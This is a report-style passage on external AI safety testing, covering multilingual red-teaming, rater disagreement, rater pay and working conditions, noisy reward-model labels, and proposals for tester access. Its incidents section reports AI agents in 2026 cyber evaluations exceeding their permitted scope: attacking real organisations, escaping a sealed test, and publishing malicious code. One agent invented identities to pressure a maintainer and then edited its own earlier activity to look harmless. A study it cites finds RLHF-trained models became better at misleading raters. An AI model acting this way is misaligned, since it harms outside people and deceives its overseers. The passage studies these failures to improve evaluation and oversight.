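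The institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, and both people and an AI model judged the answers. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so errors could arise both in translating the prompts and in judging the answers. Because the prompts were translations, the exercise mostly measured how known risks carry over into other languages and was less suited to finding risks that no one had thought of in English. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* extended the network's joint testing to AI agents.

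*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to reconcile studies that seem to disagree about whether people or automated tests find more flaws. Automated tests often find more when the researchers have already defined the threat. People from underrepresented places add more by recognising threats the researchers hadn't listed. The note also points out that translation drops slang, local euphemisms and religious or political references, which can be what makes a message dangerous.

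The same note cites an automated study that found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English questions. This comparison changes both the language and the length of the conversation, so it can't show how much the language contributed.

Studies in African languages provide clearer examples. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites work in which one model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in African-language tests. It also cites an experiment on ten models in which switching between languages made attacks nearly 47% more successful than using English alone. People in Nigeria commonly mix languages in conversation, so a test in only English or only Yoruba leaves out much of how they write.

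*Going PLACES* (2026) let testers of image-generating models use whichever languages they preferred. One prompt used the Hausa word for animals in an English sentence about a ranch in Kano state. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, testing in Nigeria and Ghana revealed harms that Western safety frameworks had not been designed to detect. This is good evidence that local testers widen coverage, but it doesn't establish how many of the new harms are serious.

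Recruiting testers only for the languages they speak can also leave out relevant expertise. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed had worked with anyone from outside computer science on this kind of testing. One participant said that a multilingual test is not necessarily multicultural, because an answer that sounds fine in English can be awkward in Korean.

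### Raters who disagree about safety

Groups of raters are easier to compare than groups of red-teamers, because every group can judge exactly the same text.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) collected unusually many ratings of each conversation between a person and a chatbot. Between 60 and 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations, and a separate group of 123 Americans rated another 350. The dataset records every rating along with the rater's background. Most safety datasets keep only one label per item, often the majority's, which can hide a minority's concerns completely. For example, the majority label is "safe" if 6 of 60 raters recognise an ethnic insult and the other 54 don't.

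Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 252 people in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters also responded more strongly than others as conversations became more harmful. A developer could therefore get a different safety score for the same chatbot by hiring different raters.

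*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) studied preferences rather than safety. It recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses, and linked each rating to a detailed profile of the participant. Participants talked with 21 models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and received no guidelines on what made a good answer. Their rankings of the models varied by region. Some of this variation reflects the different subjects people chose, since a model may handle one subject well and another badly. All the participants spoke English, so the study left out the people most likely to need a model in another language.

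### Separating noise, taste and missed risk

Disagreement between groups doesn't prove that one of them has noticed a danger. Some raters may have clicked carelessly, and others may simply dislike swearing. If so, adding them to the pool would change the score without improving oversight.

Noise is the easier problem to solve. Suppose 60% of Indian raters and 40% of American raters would call a conversation unsafe. Samples of three raters from each country will show a tie or a difference in the wrong direction about 46% of the time, but samples of 60 from each will do so less than 2% of the time. Asking the same people to rate a conversation again also helps, because careless raters change their answers more often than raters with settled opinions.

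Researchers can then use a multilevel model, which estimates several sources of disagreement at once. A simple version is

log-odds(unsafe) = a + cᵢ + rⱼ + gₖ + hᵢₖ

Here *a* is the overall tendency to call conversations unsafe, cᵢ is how alarming conversation *i* is, rⱼ is how strict rater *j* is, and gₖ is how strict that rater's group is on average. The last term, hᵢₖ, is group *k*'s particular reaction to conversation *i*. The model pulls estimates based on little data towards the average, so a group won't look strict just because it has three unusually strict members.

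If a group rates everything as slightly less safe than other groups do (a high gₖ), its members may have stricter standards or use the scale differently. If a group disagrees with the others on only a few conversations (a high hᵢₖ), its members may have noticed something the others missed, so a safety team should read those conversations first.

Groups of raters can differ consistently because their tastes differ or because one group misses a risk. Even a perfect statistical model can't distinguish these causes without evidence from outside the ratings. A researcher could explain the insult to the 54 raters who missed it and ask them to rate the answer again. Those who change their minds had lacked knowledge, while those who understand the insult but still consider the answer safe disagree with the other group about values. IMDA's 2026 contest avoided this problem by using hidden information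 as the target, but few social harms can be tested so clearly.

Background can also be a poor guide to individual judgements. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding people's demographic details did not significantly improve predictions of how each person would label toxic text. In *Annotation Alignment* (2024), Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of the 350 DICES conversations with those of ten groups defined by race and gender. They did not have enough data to tell whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others, and they found that judgements varied a great deal within each group.

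These results are consistent with the group differences that Homan and colleagues found, because two groups can differ on average even when most of their members' judgments overlap. But a developer can't get good coverage by hiring one person to represent each group. It needs several people from each, and should ask about relevant experience as well as ethnicity or nationality.

### Whether different raters produce a different model

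A change in ratings matters more if it changes how the model behaves. Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collecting 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

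The method of combining ratings also had a large effect. Training that preserved disagreement reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's choice. A developer could therefore recruit a very diverse group of raters but lose much of the benefit by recording only the majority's choice. However, less toxicity isn't always better, because a model can achieve it by avoiding legitimate subjects. The study shows that the choice of raters can influence a model, but it doesn't establish which group's model would be safest.

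### Specialists and general raters

A fact can often settle a disagreement about a medical, legal or technical answer, so mistakes are easier to distinguish from differences in taste. A general rater may choose the answer that sounds better because they lack the training or time to check it.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to health questions, some written by doctors and others by an AI model. Physicians had already sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would have little reason to expect such advice to disappear.

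The evidence on legal advice is less clear. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on advice from an AI model than on advice from a lawyer. This shows that they found the AI's advice convincing, but it may also have been correct, so counting every preference for it as a mistake would exaggerate how often participants misjudged the advice.

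Training can make a model's errors harder for raters to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. People accepted wrong answers more often from the trained models than from the same models before this training, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. The programming raters had relevant experience, so technical knowledge alone wasn't enough to catch the errors in the time allowed.

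General raters do much better on everyday questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) compared votes from the public with those of experts who looked up the facts. The public agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Ordinary disagreement among experts therefore accounts for most of the apparent gap between them and the public. Restricting this work to specialists would cost a lot and probably change few results.

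*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges could replace specialists. Dietitians and clinical psychologists chose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with an AI judge 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, while random choices would agree about half the time. Newer models would probably do better. Specialists also disagree with each other, as the judges of Amazon's attack plans did, so low agreement with one specialist doesn't by itself show that an AI judge is wrong.

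The rate at which general raters prefer fluent errors depends on the subject, the time allowed and how wrong the answer is, so these studies don't provide a single figure. A developer could measure the rate for its own tests by adding answers with known errors and recording how many each group catches. It could then reserve its specialists for questions where general raters miss errors that could hurt someone.

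## Pay and working conditions of people who rate AI outputs

A rater who would normally notice a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer may miss the error if given only five minutes to read and score the answer. Raters who fear losing their jobs may also not report instructions that make no sense.

### How developers buy ratings

A developer usually pays a contractor, which employs raters itself or finds them through staffing firms or an online platform. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* used public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply this work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose staff rate Google's AI products, employs some raters directly and gets others through at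 least seven subcontractors. The Nation (2025) published an estimate from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten such contractors.

Contractors often depend on one or two clients. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, an Australian contractor that got about 30% of its revenue from Google. A year earlier, Appen's American raters had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that it ended the contract because of the rise. Still, a contractor that can lose that much of its revenue at once has good reason to keep its prices low. Silva also found that Amazon screens the rating companies in its cloud marketplace for security and signed NDAs, but found no sign that it screens them for working conditions.

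Newer companies such as Mercor recruit professionals. Mercor pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Many people take such work because they have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

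### What raters earn

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. GlobalLogic's starting pay was $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", many of them former teachers. Anthropic told AFP that it requires contractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour (Casilli, 2025, *New Report by AFP*).

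Pay is far lower in Egypt and Kenya. Raymond (2026) surveyed about 700 Egyptian data workers, who earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms for 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. Egypt's monthly minimum wage is $147, or about $0.85 an hour for a 40-hour week, so the workers' monthly income is low partly because they work short hours. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. In the month before the survey, men earned about $200 and women about $170 from their main employer or platform.

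Specialists can earn much more. Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertisements offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts, and Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* by gadallon lists earlier offers for doctors and biologists. *The AI Training Rate Card* by AITraining.jobs compares the median rates that platforms advertise.

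| Raters | Pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic raters, 2025 | From $16 or $21 an hour | Casilli |
| Egyptian platform workers | About $1.10 an hour | Raymond |
| Kenyan data workers, 2026 | About $170 to $200 a month | WageIndicator |
| Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | $60 to $80 an hour | gadallon |
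| Physicians | $200 an hour | gadallon |
| Law, medicine and finance experts, US, December 2026 | $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |

Advertised rates are a poor guide to annual income. The $200-an-hour listing for physicians was for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, so it paid $100 to $150 in total. A researcher who interviewed workers for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that specialist tasks paying A$400 to A$800 an hour exist but are rare. Most of the workers interviewed did general labelling and normally earned A$6 a day or less.

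The best-known figure comes from a 2023 Time magazine investigation, which found that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama typically earned less than $2 an hour for removing offensive text from data for ChatGPT, as UCLA Anderson Review recounts. Much of the work has since moved to professionals in richer countries, because developers now want ratings of legal memos and medical advice. Kenyan pay does not seem to have risen much. Someone paid $200 a month for 45-hour weeks earns about $1 an hour. Kenyan workers now have an association with 1,100 members, and the contractor CloudFactory has begun offering three- and six-month contracts for new projects.

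### Unpaid hours and what the surveys can establish

Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For a worker with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours would lower pay from $15 to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would lower it to about $11.80. Over half the respondents were also not paid for the tests that qualify them for a job. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, who were unpaid for 7.8 of the 22.7 hours they spent on platforms each week.

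These surveys can't show how common such conditions are among all raters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints and missed many who had already quit. WageIndicator surveyed Kenyans just after more than 1,000 workers at Sama had lost their jobs because of Meta's departure. Findings also differ on who does this work. Three-quarters of Raymond's respondents needed platform income to pay their bills, but a survey of over 5,000 platform workers described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* classed 73% as "explorers", who often work only temporarily or occasionally.

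The industry's evidence has a similar weakness. Scale AI commissioned an Oxford Economics report that found many annotators saw the job as a step towards a better one, according to The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). Neither side's surveys compared raters' answers with correct ones, so they can't show that poor conditions lead to poor ratings. They are better evidence that particular practices exist, especially when workers at several contractors describe the same rule.

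### How working conditions could distort ratings

Of the American respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those who did said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A worker at the contractor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five. At GlobalLogic, one rater's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 for tasks that involved reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words.

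Careful raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. A five-minute limit would have forced them to skim. Fifteen minutes would have been enough to read both answers, though perhaps not to check their facts.

But quick ratings aren't always bad. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared two pieces of work took a median of 1.92 minutes and were better at identifying the higher-quality one than people who spent 4.73 minutes scoring work against an expert's checklist. Deadlines do the most harm when raters need to look something up to give a good rating.

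Raters can also lack the knowledge for a task, however much time they have. One GlobalLogic worker with no medical training had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Android Authority reports that Google's instructions used to tell raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" such as coding or math. In December 2024 Google withdrew that option and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. This could work if someone reads the notes, but if only the score reaches the developer, a well-written answer with a serious medical error may look good.

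Contractors often judge raters by whether they agree with one another, which gives raters a reason to give the answer they expect from others. When two GlobalLogic raters disagree, they meet to settle the difference, and one worker said the more domineering person bullies the other into changing the rating. In the earlier example, only 6 of 60 raters recognised an ethnic insult. If a contractor paid each rater for matching a randomly chosen colleague, those six would match about 8% of the time by answering honestly and 92% by calling the conversation safe.

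Fear of suspension may also discourage raters from questioning instructions. Nearly a third of the American respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. An NDA makes it harder for raters to ask anyone outside the project whether an instruction makes sense. Bad instructions are especially harmful because they can lead every rater to make the same mistake, and the raters' agreement then looks like a sign of quality.

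Disturbing material gives raters another reason to leave. Employers had asked 70% of the American respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. Repeated exposure might also change how harmful an answer has to be before a rater objects, though the survey didn't measure this.

Projects also end too quickly for people to become good at them. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer called Katya. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software, and never told her who the client was. The project paused after two days, and managers cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another project. The training call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she rated chatbot conversations until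 she could no longer stay awake.

Workers say the platform Remotasks suddenly cut off Kenyans in March 2024 and left wages unpaid. Its parent company said it had reduced its presence in Kenya, closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for all completed tasks. In either case, a developer that loses a country's raters also loses people who know its languages and customs. Experience is scarce even without such a cut-off, as the median American survey respondent had been with their employer for one year.

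### Whether better pay produces better ratings

In 2009, Mason and Watts tested how pay affected work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve work under some conditions. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles containing 20 spelling mistakes for a base payment of $0.50. Workers offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus. Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally, tripling their base pay, showed the same modest improvement.

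Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when they are large enough to notice and when extra effort improves the result. An employer can test the second condition by checking whether people who spend longer on a task do it better. Ho and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Mason and Watts to what workers believed they had to do to get paid. If workers don't know what standard the employer will accept, higher pay gives them a reason to be careful, because they would lose more money if their work were rejected. In the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions made the standard clearer. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment for finding a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

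By this reasoning, paying more should help most with ratings that require checking a medical or legal claim, and least with quick judgements of tone. Cutting pay may be especially harmful to the quality of ratings. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus had no effect by itself, but quality fell when the second of two similar tasks offered a smaller bonus than the first.

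The way a bonus is calculated also affects accuracy. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their colleagues' answers. That suits questions with a right answer that raters can find, but it would reward raters who noticed the ethnic insult for ignoring it if they expected their colleagues to miss it.

No experiment seems to have randomly varied pay or deadlines among people rating chatbot answers. Newer studies show that ratings are unstable even without unusual pressure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

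In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) paid 50 people above their platform's minimum rate to choose between AI answers. In a fifth of cases, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. This suggests that many of the choices weren't firmly held, so higher pay alone would not make ratings reliable. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since people may have forgotten what they chose or been unwilling to complain.

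### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater paid a fixed amount per task can finish sooner by asking a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts, but they studied only 44 workers and one kind of task.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44% had noticed the use of language models in their data. Because this figure is a share of researchers rather than workers, it can't show whether the practice has grown since 2023. Nearly all of them had expected the problem, but half were unsure what precautions to take. They mostly detected it through a distinctive writing style or unusually fast answers. Neither sign would reliably reveal language model use in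 one-click ratings, because a click has no writing style and workers can wait a few minutes before clicking.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports disabling copying and pasting and checking for bots to try to prevent the problem. Neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Monitoring software like Mercor's can catch more, but it may put off the professionals developers most want to hire.

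The same study found that its 165 crowd workers agreed with human coders less often than language models did. A rater who secretly used a chatbot might therefore have produced better labels, but the developer would still be wrong to count them as independent human opinions. If the rater's chatbot is closely related to the model under test, both are likely to miss the same errors.

### From a rushed rating to a model's behaviour

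Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two answers about a blood pressure drug. One is long and confident but gives the wrong dose, and the other is short and correct. The rater chooses the long one. (In 2023 Google's training documents asked raters to judge a chatbot's doses for such a drug, while its guidelines said a "rigorous fact check" was unnecessary, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.)

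The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. It gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely, so the mistaken rating raises the score of the wrong dose. One mistake among 100,000 ratings has almost no effect. But if hurried raters regularly favour long, confident answers, the reward model learns to score those qualities highly. When the developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, its answers become longer and more confident whether or not the dose is right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters favoured longer answers until repetition became a problem.

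Random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If careful raters would choose response A over response B 90% of the time, and haste reverses 10% of ratings at random, raters still choose A in 82% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If haste reverses 30%, they choose A in 66%. The reward model can learn that A is better, but from weaker evidence.

Wu measured this by reversing some labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training small reward models on the altered data. The table shows how often the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on test pairs.

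| Labels reversed | Preferences changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Hurried raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where errors do the most harm. But Wu reversed the labels on all of those pairs, and real raters would get some right by chance. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

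Wu then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. With half the labels reversed, the picked answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model scored its picks higher as the number of available answers grew. The experiment tested how well reward models select answers, not how well they train a chatbot. The answers were also judged by another reward model, trained on the original labels, which contain mistakes too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the ratings in that dataset are noisy, though these probably include many close calls on which sensible people differ.

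*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a milder effect. Its reward model scored 84.3% on a standard benchmark with the original labels, 80.4% after the researchers replaced a quarter of them with random ones, and 75.7% after they replaced half. This finding is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because replacing half the labels in a two-way choice with random ones reverses only about a quarter of them.

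Errors that lean in one direction are more worrying than random ones, because collecting more ratings doesn't cancel them out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since this filter could also remove people who were unsure for good reasons.

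No published study seems to trace how real ratings from an overworked team affect a commercial chatbot. Google says its contractors' ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" and are one of many measures of how well its systems work. If so, rushed ratings would mainly mislead Google about its products' quality, which could still lead it to release an unsafe answer or leave one uncorrected.

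### What contractors and developers do about it

Contractors check raters by mixing questions with known answers into their work. According to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, the contractor Surge AI monitors how accurately raters answer these questions and how often they agree with each other, and it lets developers specify narrow profiles of the raters they want. Questions with known answers are good at detecting carelessness, but they only test for mistakes that the contractor anticipated.

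Asking several people to rate the same answer reduces random errors. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16%. But if each is wrong 60% of the time because the wrong answer sounds better, a majority of five is wrong about 68% of the time. Repeated ratings therefore help when raters make mistakes because they are tired, but make the result less accurate when nearly all of them lack the relevant knowledge.

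Hiring specialists can solve that second problem if the contractor gives them suitable work. One rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer recruited experts in particular areas of biology but gave them the same tasks as everyone else. A cheaper approach is to buy a small number of careful ratings and use them to correct the rest. *CleanRM* (2026) develops a method for this and argues that a single correction for the whole dataset won't work because error rates differ from one comparison to the next.

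Some companies say they have improved conditions. Appen told Silva's organisation, SOMO, that its new rates ensure workers earn at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said its safeguards do the same. These changes may be worthwhile for the workers' sake, but neither company reported whether ratings improved.

Developers also replace raters with AI models, which don't get tired or need the income. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that workers at GlobalLogic allege their ratings are training such a replacement. When Wu told AI judges to reconsider choices they had already made, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. This weakness may rarely matter in practice, because an automated system need not include anyone who challenges the judges' choices. A mistake in the system can affect far more ratings. Wu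 cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset of AI ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data months after its release.

A developer that uses AI for most ratings still needs people to check the AI judge, but far fewer of them, so it could afford to give each one more time and better pay. Their mistakes would also matter more, because an error in their ratings could affect how the judge scores every answer.

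## Proposals to admit more testers, and evidence from other kinds of inspection

The strongest argument for limiting who may test AI systems is that a tester with an unfiltered model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened several times in 2026.

### Harm caused by testing

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a simulated hacking task 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an AI agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

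AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some runs contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

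On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed internal test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The six runs took place in a test environment operated by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

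In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within an hour. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, according to the company's disclosure, quoted in Willison (2026).

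Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its staff normally check whether an invented company name is already in use, but missed this little-known site. The company also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations. A schedule that short leaves little time to check a test environment, though the company doesn't blame the deadline for the mistake.

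### Whether stricter vetting would have helped

Vetting and nationality rules would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. AISI is a government body that screens its recruits, developers had chosen Irregular themselves, and OpenAI's models escaped during the company's internal testing. Nothing suggests that a tester meant to cause harm, and nationality rules don't stop engineers from leaving a connection open by mistake.

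The remedies are also technical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside organisations that test unreleased models with weakened safeguards against hacking. These organisations should normally isolate the test environment from the internet and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, state what is off limits, and have a monitor that can stop a run. The list contains no vetting or nationality requirement. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes that AISI made.

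Clear instructions alone would not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident in simulation and added a section to Mythos 5's notes with instructions not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also drew a technical lesson from the incidents. He said the companies have to get better at security, and everyone doing this kind of analysis needs to understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive" (quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

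The risk of accidents is still an argument for limiting how many organisations run dangerous tests. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance per year of a serious configuration error. The chance of at least one error per year is about 10% with five organisations and 64% with fifty. But this is a reason to limit the number of test environments, not the number or nationality of the people who use them, because fifty teams could take turns in five well-built facilities.

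The lack of malicious testers in these incidents is also weak evidence against vetting, because vetting may have kept such people out and a competent spy would not have been noticed. An older leak shows that who gets access can matter. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify this as accidental exposure and blame weak protections, but one of the recipients presumably passed the model on.

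The incidents also reduced the amount of testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August and had resumed most of its work by 1 October. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, but paused its own only briefly. One careless tester can therefore cause other testers to lose access, which gives those testers a reason to support minimum technical standards.

The proposals below would relax different restrictions, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

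| Proposal | Restriction it would change | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Match security to the access given | Uniform vetting and access limits | Argument, based on expert workshops |
| Embed assessors in companies | Shallow access | Two pilots, and analogy with nuclear power and banking |
| Have a clearinghouse assign and pay evaluators | The developer's choice of tester | A randomised experiment in another field |
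| Grade audits and inspect the auditors | Little outside trust in auditors | Argument for the grades, observational evidence from accounting for the inspections |
| Recognise allies' vetting | Nationality and clearance rules | Analogy with military secrets |
| Open bounties to anyone | Hiring and invitation rules | Direct evidence, but no controlled comparison |
| Give AI systems part of the work | Scarce expertise and money | Early use, with mixed results |

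### Matching security to access

The report by Hurel and colleagues comes from a taskforce at the think tank RUSI. It proposes an Access–Risk Matrix to replace the choice between trusting a tester completely and refusing access. The rows and columns pair six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, with the security risks that each could create. The risks are:

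- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the methods used to build it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

Each pairing gets a severity rating, which indicates which protections are suitable and whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. A tester who only sends queries might need a secure login that expires on a set date, while one who handles the model's weights might have to work under supervision on the developer's premises.

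In the earlier cost-benefit calculation, narrower access reduces L, the harm a leak would do. If it cuts that harm from $1 billion to $1 million, the acceptable chance of a leak can rise a thousandfold, and many people who could not meet the stricter standard could meet the looser one.

Security still costs money, and even low-level access needs some protection. METR (2026) describes the theft of its access key in March. A researcher with no access to sensitive data had put an AI-written application on a personal server, and a bug in the application switched off its login check. The thieves used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR has since hired a security lead and bought more help from outside consultants. A university group or a small non-profit in Nairobi might not be able to afford either, so a security requirement can exclude people much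 as a fee would.

The matrix reflects the judgement of 39 experts, many of them consulted in three workshops between October and December 2025, with financial support from Google. Its ratings are indicative and aren't backed by experiments or by counts of how often each kind of breach occurs. The report focuses on people who steal or mishandle a model and mostly leaves aside models that misbehave on their own. RUSI published it in May, two months before AISI discovered its incident, so a revised version should include harm done by the model under test.

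### Assessors inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees doing the same work. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, where the company can control what they take away. They could then check things that a remote tester can't, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from an internal monitoring system.

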